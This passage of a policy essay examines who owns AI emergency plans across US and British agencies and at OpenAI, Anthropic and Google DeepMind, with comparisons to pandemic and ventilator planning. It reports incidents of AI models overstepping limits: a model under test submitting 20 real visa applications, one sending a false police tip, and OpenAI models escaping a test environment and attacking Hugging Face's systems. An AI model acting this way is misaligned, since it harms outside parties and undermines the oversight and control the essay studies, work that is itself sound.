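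Some of the statistical evidence also favors newcomers. In Lewis's study, managers who had worked in Congress, the White House or other public management posts scored about 8.5 to 14 points higher on the clarity of a program's purpose and design, though not on planning, management or results. This suggests that an appointee could be good at deciding what a plan is for, even if a career official is better at maintaining it. Lewis also cites research finding that state economic forecasts were most accurate when either the agency's head or its staff, but not both, had civil service protection. A mix of veterans and newcomers may therefore work better than an office made up entirely of one or the other.

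Replacing people can also remove those who do their jobs badly. Akhtari and colleagues acknowledge that political control can make public employees more accountable and keep them from becoming entrenched. In the schools they studied, any such benefits were smaller than the damage. An emergency office whose long-serving director never holds an exercise might well benefit from a new director. The best time to replace a plan's owner is probably while the outgoing official can still explain the plan to the successor, who can then decide what to discard.

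### Why emergency plans are harder to study

Teachers, paramedics and aircraft workers do their jobs often enough for researchers to calculate averages. A government may use a particular emergency plan once in twenty years, or never, so nobody has a reliable λ for this kind of work. It could be higher than Lockheed's, because a good written plan preserves some knowledge without practice. It could also be lower, because a three-hour tabletop exercise gives people much less to remember than months of building a plane.

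In the forgetting model, knowledge also declines smoothly, but in a small office it may disappear all at once when the only person who knows the plan leaves. An average loss of 39 percent a year means little if the response depends on whether one official remembers which committee to call.

None of these studies measures the duty of watching for the event that should trigger a plan, either. Paramedics respond to calls and teachers follow a timetable, but someone could own a pandemic plan for ten years without having to decide whether an outbreak was the start of the emergency.

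Exercises are the most promising source of better evidence. An agency could run the same scenario before and after a change of staff, without warning the participants, and compare how long each group took to find the plan and call the right people. Past exercises are less useful because GAO couldn't obtain detailed records for many of them.

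## Who owns government plans for AI emergencies

The US government has no public plan for its own response to a serious AI emergency. It may have a secret one, since governments often don't publish such plans. The public documents are guidance for companies, several presidential orders that assign parts of the work, and older plans that would cover some of the possible damage.

If someone used an AI model to help make a pathogen, the Biological Incident Annex would apply. For a cyberattack, a 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. Both apply whether a person or a machine caused the damage. But nobody designed them for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and hasn't yet hurt anyone.

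### Twenty visa applications

The government had to deal with a mild case of this kind in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

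Anthropic reported an incident to the department on October 8. The next day the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A week later, three agencies published guidance, labeled voluntary, that includes notifying the government among its practices. A company's lawyer could reasonably be unsure whether reporting is mandatory.

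*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Three agencies published it: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The practices include limiting what an agent can reach, building ways to stop it quickly, deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and running drills. After an incident, companies are advised to preserve the evidence and strengthen their controls before restarting the agent. This is good advice for a company's own contingency plan, but it doesn't cover what the government would do after a company calls to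 report an incident.

The guidance also gives the clearest public definition so far of a trigger. US agencies have used at least three definitions of an AI incident in less than two years, and they would treat the visa applications differently:

| Source of definition | What counts | The visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook, January 2025 | An event that endangers the security of an AI system, or of systems and information connected with it | Probably not, since nobody attacked the model |
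| NIST's working definition, May 2026 | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm | Doubtful, since the department processed none of them |
| Joint guidance, October 2026 | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits | Probably yes |

*AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), lists the first two definitions side by side because each covers a different kind of event. The October definition adds cases where the model crosses a boundary without harming anybody outside the company, but excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

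These thresholds, like those in the 2016 pandemic playbook, are low so that officials can act early, but somebody still has to notice the event. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay by only a few days, because most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened.

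### What happened to the duties of 2023 and 2024

When President Biden left office, several agencies had duties that would have mattered in an AI emergency. Most of these duties came from presidential orders, and none gave an agency full ownership of a plan.

| Duty | Who held it in early January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting safety test results from developers of the most powerful models | Commerce Department, under the October 2023 executive order | Ended on January 20, 2025; a voluntary form of government review followed in June 2026 |
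| Assessing AI risks to power, water and similar services every year | The departments responsible, reporting to Homeland Security under the same order | The order's requirement ended; unclear whether departments continued |
| Arranging tests of new models and warning developers about dangerous abilities | AI Safety Institute, under the October 2024 national security memorandum | Testing kept at the renamed institute; status of the duty to warn unclear |
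| Investigating major cyber incidents afterward | Cyber Safety Review Board | Members dismissed in January 2025; unclear who would do this for an AI incident |
| Maintaining the playbook for AI cyber incidents | CISA | Its definition remained in use; upkeep unclear |

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The White House argued that the order had burdened AI companies and threatened American leadership in the technology. That argument had some merit as a complaint about regulation, but the revocation also ended the order's yearly risk assessments, which required more work from departments than from companies.

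The status of the October 2024 memorandum is less clear. It made the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, the main contact between the government and AI developers. If any agency found that a model's abilities could seriously endanger the public, the institute was supposed to tell the developer and pass on recommendations. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to cancel, but he didn't revoke this one by name. Presidential directives don't lapse, so it still binds the agencies unless he has since canceled it. An official at the institute could therefore still be responsible for warning developers, even if no one senior expects the official to do so.

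In January 2025, Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying that it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board's legal basis remained, but it had no members. Biden had ordered its creation in 2021 to study serious hacks, much as air accident investigators study crashes, and it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies when the memberships ended. The board had no special responsibility for AI, but it was the obvious body to write an independent after-action report if an AI system broke into other companies' networks.

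CISA published its AI playbook six days before the inauguration, after two tabletop exercises in 2024 with AI companies and other agencies. The playbook describes how companies and the government should voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. Like the continuity policy that Biden signed on his last full day, it passed almost at once to people who hadn't ordered it. It has fared better than the 2016 pandemic playbook in at least one respect, because NIST staff knew about it and used it. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) refers to a working definition that NIST shares with the playbook. Someone at CISA may also be updating the playbook and practicing with it, but the agency lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, so this is uncertain.

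### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The AI Safety Institute has had three names since it opened in late 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models and remained the industry's main contact in the government, but it focused more on national security and foreign competitors. This change of name probably mattered little to someone reporting a dangerous model.

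Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from this order. A new term can make old plans harder to find. An official searching for "SI control incident" won't find CISA's playbook. That may matter more if the staff who remember the playbook have left.

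Changes of leader have been more disruptive. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the center's acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He can presumably speak for the center within the Commerce Department, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

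The center is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News reported that staff had left but didn't say how many. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The evaluations may still reach officials who need them, but outsiders, including other countries' testers, can no longer use them to check whether the center is watching for the right things.

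According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the center might gain influence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Both could happen. The second point has some weight in emergencies, because NIST has no power to order a company to stop a model, so a warning that stays inside NIST is of little use. But an informal arrangement is easy to lose, because the next head of that White House office might not know that the center is supposed to call.

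### The duties that Trump added

The administration has also created new work on AI emergencies, and by late 2026 it was doing more of this work in public than a year earlier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about winning what the official website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, calls a race for global dominance, but it includes a short section on responding to AI incidents. That section says officials should prepare so that a failing AI system does as little damage as possible to critical services.

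The section has three main measures, each with a different state of completion:

1. NIST, including CAISI, was to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment for incident teams, such as portable "fly-away kits". NIST has started this.
2. CISA was to revise its general playbooks for cyber incidents to cover AI, and have agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers. It is unclear whether CISA has finished.
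3. The Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office were to encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems. The October 2026 guidance contributes to this, but an instruction to encourage something has no obvious end.

NIST moved slowly at first, holding a workshop on May 14, 2026, almost ten months after the plan. In their slides, Raunak and Cihon still asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient, and they proposed separate work on attacks against AI and on harm from misuse or malfunction. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The bulletin lists as future work updating NIST's main cyber response guide and clarifying who is responsible for what. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, the October guidance had given companies something to use, but NIST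 was still collecting views on the division of responsibility.

NIST has maintained its main response guide through six changes of president, probably because the institute is mostly career scientists and few politicians have any reason to fight over it. Nelson traces the guide from a first document in 1991 through editions in 2004, 2012 and 2025. But the thirteen-year gap before the latest edition would be far too long for AI, and NIST can't convene the government or activate a response.

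In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a reversal. The resulting testing framework was ready in August, but the White House had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't check whether the framework specifies who decides what to do about a dangerous result.

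The administration still prefers cooperation to rules. The vice president presented this as a strength when the White House announced an agreement with AI executives, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic chose to report the visa applications itself, which supports this view. A company that trusts officials may contact them before it knows whether it has to. But Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they keep their promises.

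### Who would do what in an emergency

The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a central owner. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, and that he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the agreement with the companies. Stan also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, is building the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and other problems. Naming one person for the reporting system is an improvement on the playbook's "should be regularly convened", which doesn't say who should do the convening.

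| Duty of a plan owner | Who appears to perform it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the text current | NIST, the NSA and CISA, for the companies' guidance | Who maintains a plan for the government's own response, if there is one |
| Practice | Companies, if they follow the guidance | Whether the task force's leaders have rehearsed together |
| Watch for the trigger | Companies first, with testing by CAISSI and reports through Michael's system | Penalties for silence, and a common scale of severity |
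| Secure staff and money | Commerce Department, for CAISSI | Who pays for a response across several departments |
| Convene or activate | Possibly Clayton, as the task force's chair | Who can order a response, and with what legal powers |

Practice is the duty with the least public evidence. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, runs tabletop exercises on AI failures. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave international consequences. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation on this work, warns that few organizations are prepared. The exercises behind CISA's playbook took place under Biden. No exercise for the current leaders is publicly known, though they may have held one in secret.

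Companies also have more than one place to report incidents. The October guidance includes channels for sharing them with NIST, the NSA and CISA, while Michael is designing a process for the task force. Companies might notify everyone, but they could also be as unsure whom to contact as the states were in Crimson Contagion. A single telephone number, staffed day and night, would solve much of this problem.

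The task force may not last long enough to settle who owns these plans. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. In the meantime, the president's science advisers will study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Trump could extend the task force or give its work to a permanent office. If he does neither, Michael's reporting system could lose its owner, as the work on biological exercises did in 2022.

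The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its four leaders are political appointees. NIST and CISA are safer because Congress created both, but that protects the agencies more than their AI work, which a future director could drop. Even a law written for one office gives limited protection, as OPPR showed when it sat empty for a year.

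Congress also has to renew some of the older supporting laws. In November 2026 a federal AI task force, presumably the same one, discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A 2015 law encourages companies to share such information and protects them from some lawsuits over what they share. That law was then close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If it lapsed, companies would face more legal risk for making the reports the task force wanted.

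### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name and emphasis, but with less disruption. A Conservative government opened it in November 2023, building on a task force from earlier that year. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. The government said the institute's work wouldn't change, and added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

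Most of the institute's staff didn't have to leave when the government changed, because British civil servants normally stay. Kyle moved to another post that September, and the institute carried on under a new minister. The larger budget must help too, because an office with about $80 million a year is more likely than one with $10 million to still have several people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities after its director leaves.

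Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. It belongs to a government department, and a minister could merge or close it without a new law. It mainly tests models and does research, so it owns only part of an emergency response. In Britain one department normally leads on each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in a committee called COBR when several departments have to act. It is not publicly clear which department would lead if a model escaped its developer's control. The institute would almost certainly advise, and its staff would probably recognize the problem before the other officials involved, but they couldn't command the police or shut down a data center.

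### Proposals for a permanent owner

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early warning system that would cover some of these gaps. If a company or an outside tester discovered, for instance, that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, it would send the evidence to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how serious the danger was and pass the evidence to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. They might then have time to act before other developers reached the same capability.

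The proposal does fairly well on ownership. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to assign the coordinator, so a new president couldn't abolish the role without Congress. They would let either Congress or the president choose the agencies that lead the defenders. If the president chose them by order, the next administration could revoke the order, and the coordinator would keep receiving warnings that nobody was obliged to act on. The coordinator would also need career staff and its own money to avoid ending up like OPPR, the White House pandemic office. The proposal deals mainly with watching for the trigger and alerting people, so someone else would have to plan and practice the response.

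Hoefer says GovAI, a research organization, has recommended that reporting systems also cover near-misses and encourage companies to be candid early. But he points out that a frank report about which safeguard failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company as to an official trying to prevent the next incident.

Since 1976, pilots have reported close calls confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system and waives penalties for many unintentional violations. The system has continued under every president since Gerald Ford. NIST could run a similar system for AI, since it can't fine anyone and already has a channel for such reports. But pilots' reports can wait for analysts to find a pattern, whereas a report that a model is copying itself to outside computers has to reach someone who can order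 a response, and within minutes. Even if NIST could keep the records for decades, it might not be the right place to send urgent reports.

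## Who owns AI companies' fallback plans

Companies also change owners and leaders, and a buyer may not want to keep all the promises made by the company it acquires. The US government learned this from a contract for cheap ventilators to stockpile for a pandemic.

### Newport Medical's ventilators

In September 2010 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that pays companies to develop emergency drugs and equipment, hired Newport Medical Instruments, a California ventilator maker, to develop portable ventilators. They had to be cheap and easy to use because hospitals might need thousands of them after a flu epidemic or a bioweapon attack (Nafziger 2010, *BARDA funds cheap ventilators for horror scenarios*). The contract was worth $6.7 million over three years (BioSpace, *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) Funds Development*).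 Each machine was to cost less than $3,000. Portable ventilators with the features BARDA wanted then cost $6,000 to $30,000 (Infection Control Today, *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators*).

Covidien, a larger maker of medical devices, announced in March 2012 that it would buy Newport for about $108 million. Integris Equipment's *Covidien to Acquire Newport Medical Instruments* (2012) quotes a Covidien executive saying the company wanted products in which it could develop "a global competitive advantage". A low-priced machine for a government warehouse did not obviously fit that strategy.

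*Medtronic responds to NY Times story about failed ventilator contract* (Whooley, 2020) summarizes the New York Times' findings on the next two years. Newport had planned to apply for market approval in September 2013. After buying Newport, Covidien asked the government for more money and moved Newport's executives to jobs away from the project. By 2014 the government had received no ventilators. Covidien said it wanted to end the contract, and the government canceled it.

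Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, gave a different explanation. It said Covidien had discovered "significant gaps" between what Newport had promised and what it could deliver. Covidien couldn't build the ventilator for anything close to the target price, and the machine hadn't been approved for newborns, which the contract required. If Medtronic is right, the project was already in trouble when Covidien bought Newport, and Covidien was the first to admit it.

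The replacement contract helps test this explanation. In September 2014, BARDA gave Philips Respironics $13.8 million and 36 months to develop a stockpile ventilator. The contract also set a fixed price of $32.8 million for a later stage (SAM Daily, 2014). HHS ordered 10,000 ventilators from Philips in September 2019. If the $32.8 million was for those machines, they cost $3,280 each, not far above Newport's target. A price near that target was therefore probably achievable, at least for a company as large as Philips. But Philips needed almost five years to get its design through the FDA. ProPublica's *Taxpayers paid millions to design a low-cost ventilator for a pandemic* found that HHS then gave Philips nearly another year to produce the first machine. When COVID-19 arrived, almost a decade after the Newport contract, the stockpile had received no ventilators from either project.

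BARDA remained responsible for its part of the plan throughout. It noticed that Newport's ventilators weren't coming and hired another company in the same year. Its mistake was to rely on one supplier, whose new parent company could reassign everyone who knew the design. A government that has ordered ventilators can at least see that none have arrived, whereas nobody outside an AI company is expecting the company to deliver a working fallback plan.

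*Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on contingency plans for AI models that prove dangerous after the usual safety checks, recommends that developers keep dedicated teams to design and maintain such plans. It also advises them to agree with customers beforehand that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. A business that has built its product on a model will object to losing it overnight.

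### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision without having to wait for the group, and the board can reverse that decision.

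Under OpenAI's framework, one person has the power to pause or withdraw a model and can name a delegate, but there is no line of succession. This could matter if the company's leadership changes suddenly. In November 2023, a month before OpenAI published its first framework, the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and two interim chief executives followed within days before he returned. An engineer handling an emergency that week could reasonably have been unsure whose orders would still be valid the next day.

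In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how serious an incident is, notifying the right teams and containing the damage. The public document doesn't identify who leads those teams, though an engineer would need to know whom to call. Its section on responsibility names the legal entities a regulator could fine, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks.

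The text of the governance framework has a much clearer owner. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. The company must assess the document at least once a year and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Seven posts or groups may propose changes, including the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems. If OpenAI abolished one of those posts, the others could still propose changes, which makes this arrangement sturdier than the one for the 2016 pandemic playbook.

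AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made the Preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills. The company recommended holding them at least once a year to build "muscle memory", a phrase that a participant in the January 2017 transition exercise also used. The 2025 version appears to have dropped the drills, and the governance framework doesn't mention them, though the company may well still run them. After a real incident, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so even an after-action report is optional.

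### OpenAI's teams and their leaders

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff about once every few months since early 2024.

| Date | What changed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes after both its leaders resign | Other research groups; John Schulman leads alignment research until he leaves in August |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, who set up the Preparedness team, moves to another research job | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela becomes head of preparedness |
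| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns | Other teams, including the chief economist's |
| Early 2025 | Quiñonero Candela steps down | The Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro arrives from Anthropic as head of preparedness; Mission Alignment closes | Mission Alignment's members take other roles |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, leaves | Safety merges with research under a new vice president |
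| End of July 2026 | OpenAI splits up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Leaders for three kinds of risk, all under Saachi Jain, the new head of safety |

Most of the teams that closed did not own a contingency plan. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. When OpenAI closed the team, it said that spreading the members across other groups would integrate safety more deeply into research. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said that safety had taken a back seat to products. Alignment research continued at OpenAI, and the clearer loss was computing power. The company had promised the team a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got it.

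AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Brundage thought neither was, and said he could do more about it from outside the company. After he left, OpenAI still had people working on parts of the question but no team responsible for all of it. Mission Alignment worked on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", according to a company description quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). OpenAI disbanded that team, and its leader became the company's "chief futurist". None of this suggests that OpenAI lost an emergency procedure.

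The Preparedness team's work came much closer to that of a plan owner. It tested models for catastrophic risks, which is how OpenAI would notice that a model had reached a dangerous level, and it was supposed to run the drills. It also lost its leaders quickly. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had moved Mądry the year after he founded the team. His successor led the team for well under a year.

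*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that when Quiñonero Candela stepped down, a spokesperson said Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The company had apparently not announced that Agarwal had this role. A former employee told the same outlet that it had been hard to tell "what we had promised, if we had done it" or who was responsible for it. This is one person's view, and the employee may have worked in a different part of the company. But if employees don't know who owns a plan, they can't report problems with it to that person.

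In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness to lead the framework's strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). By then the company evidently thought the job needed one senior person. Scandinaro joined about two months later. By August 2026 OpenAI described having separate leaders for different risks.

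*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported Heidecke's departure and the merger of safety with research on July 11. Those changes affected the whole safety organization, whereas the Financial Times report concerned only the Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) said that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

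This closely resembles the 2018 argument over the White House pandemic directorate, and OpenAI gives a reason much like Tim Morrison's. According to CTech, the company describes the change as a deeper integration of safety into development. The argument has some merit, because a cybersecurity specialist who works alongside the people building a model will probably hear about a problem sooner. OpenAI has also kept one person above all the specialists, so the duty of combining their warnings may not have disappeared, but it now belongs to a head of safety who has many other things to do.

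### A trigger in the same summer

OpenAI's plan was tested soon after the reorganization finished. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models might have crossed the level at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary halt. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in another model, Astra.

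The framework left part of the planning for the most dangerous models until later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the responses to Critical models were "not yet specified". OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had decided on them. In its August announcement, OpenAI explained that it had written the framework as a guide for spotting new capabilities and "then planning what our company would do". The shelter planners of the 1970s had also left much of their work until a crisis began.

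OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were a significant number of research projects that didn't yet meet tougher security standards. Smaller training runs continued. A critic could say that OpenAI stopped less than its framework required, and the company could answer that it was writing the missing safeguards as it went and applying them one project at a time. Still, people at OpenAI noticed the trigger and stopped some expensive work within weeks of a major reorganization, a better response than the White House's in early 2020.

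The same announcement contains the most precise rule about who may stop an activity. When the company's monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". They don't have to prove first that anything is wrong. But because three teams share the duty, each could assume that another is about to act. A drill would show fairly quickly whether that happens.

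OpenAI changed its practices before it updated its written framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. Four weeks later, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. For at least those weeks, someone who wanted to know the procedure for a Critical model had to read a series of blog posts or ask a colleague.

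### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and created the post of responsible scaling officer to make sure the company follows it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post for the first year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Anthropic announced the handover together with a new version of the policy, so people outside the company could see who had the job.

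Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the officer most of a plan owner's duties, including proposing updates to the board, approving decisions to train or release models, ensuring the work had enough money and staff, and handling reports that the company had broken its own rules. The policy also committed the company to maintaining the position, which is as close as any of the three companies has come to a rule on succession. It didn't name a deputy to act when the officer was ill or had just resigned.

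The 2024 policy was also unusually specific about what would happen if safeguards were inadequate. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could first approve temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one until the company could meet the required standard. Anthropic also promised to prepare procedures for pausing training, responding to a theft of its models and handling serious failures in models already in use, and to practice them in exercises. OpenAI's later documents don't require such exercises.

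In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its original commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Under the third version of the policy, it would consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told TIME that stopping while others carried on wouldn't help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

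Anthropic revised the plan deliberately, and no reorganization or departure explains the change. The plan still had an owner, who defended the revision in public. The new condition is arguably too weak, and it is harder to apply than the old one. A test can show that a safeguard has failed, but whether Anthropic leads the field is a matter of opinion that the company's leaders could debate for weeks. Anthropic would reply that the old promise had little value because pressure from competitors would have forced the company to break it.

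Anthropic still seems to have delayed training at least once under the weaker promise. A company spokesperson said in November 2026 that it had put off the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for more security work.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. In the first version, the company said it would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep a model below a critical level, if the model approached that level before the precautions were ready.

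The February 2025 version of the framework named the bodies that would approve the response: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. It listed them with "such as" and "and/or", so a reader can't tell which of them decides in a given case. The AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg led as of April 2025, was also to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after the appropriate body accepts a written argument that the model is safe enough. In September 2025 the company extended this kind of review to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

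A council has one clear advantage over an officer: when a member leaves, the council still exists and the remaining members know what it decided last time. It is less suited to an emergency because its members have to meet, and the published framework doesn't specify who may withdraw a model in the middle of the night or which member answers for a wrong decision. Google has decades of experience with outages and security breaches in its other products, so it very likely has someone on call who can turn a model off, but that person may not know what the AGI Safety Council would want.

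| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards prove inadequate | No release; a Critical model also needs safeguards during development | 2024 policy: temporary measures, then withdrawal in favor of a less capable model; pause promise weakened in 2026 | No general release until a company body accepts the safety argument |
| Who may pause or withdraw a model | Chief executive or a delegate; three teams for urgent alerts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | One or more councils |
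| Who replaces that person | Delegate allowed, no line of succession | Company must keep the officer's post; no deputy named | Councils continue; no individual named |
| Practice runs | Promised in 2023, apparently dropped in 2025 | Promised in the 2024 policy | No published requirement found in the framework |

The table compares written promises, and a company with thin documents could be better prepared than one with thorough ones. OpenAI's actions in August, for example, went beyond what it had written down. But outsiders and employees on their first day can check only the documents.

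### What the law requires

Two sets of outside rules now bear on who is responsible inside these companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, binds the largest developers and took effect in January 2026.

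The EU code goes further on ownership. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organization. The code separates four tasks:

- overseeing how the company manages the risks, which falls to a supervisory board or one of its committees;
- "ownership" of the risks, which includes managing the response to serious incidents and belongs to senior executives and the managers under them;
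- supporting and monitoring that work, normally under an executive who doesn't run the business that creates the risk;
- giving independent assurance that it all functions, for example through an internal auditor.

The companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A continuity official in a US department would recognize most of this.

The code doesn't require a company to publish anyone's name, appoint a deputy or arrange a handover when an executive leaves. A company could satisfy it by assigning incidents to "the head of safety" and still have nobody who knows the procedure for a month after that person resigns. The public also sees less than the regulator. OpenAI calls its governance framework a "publicly available summary" of the one it keeps for EU purposes, so the full version may name positions that the summary leaves out.

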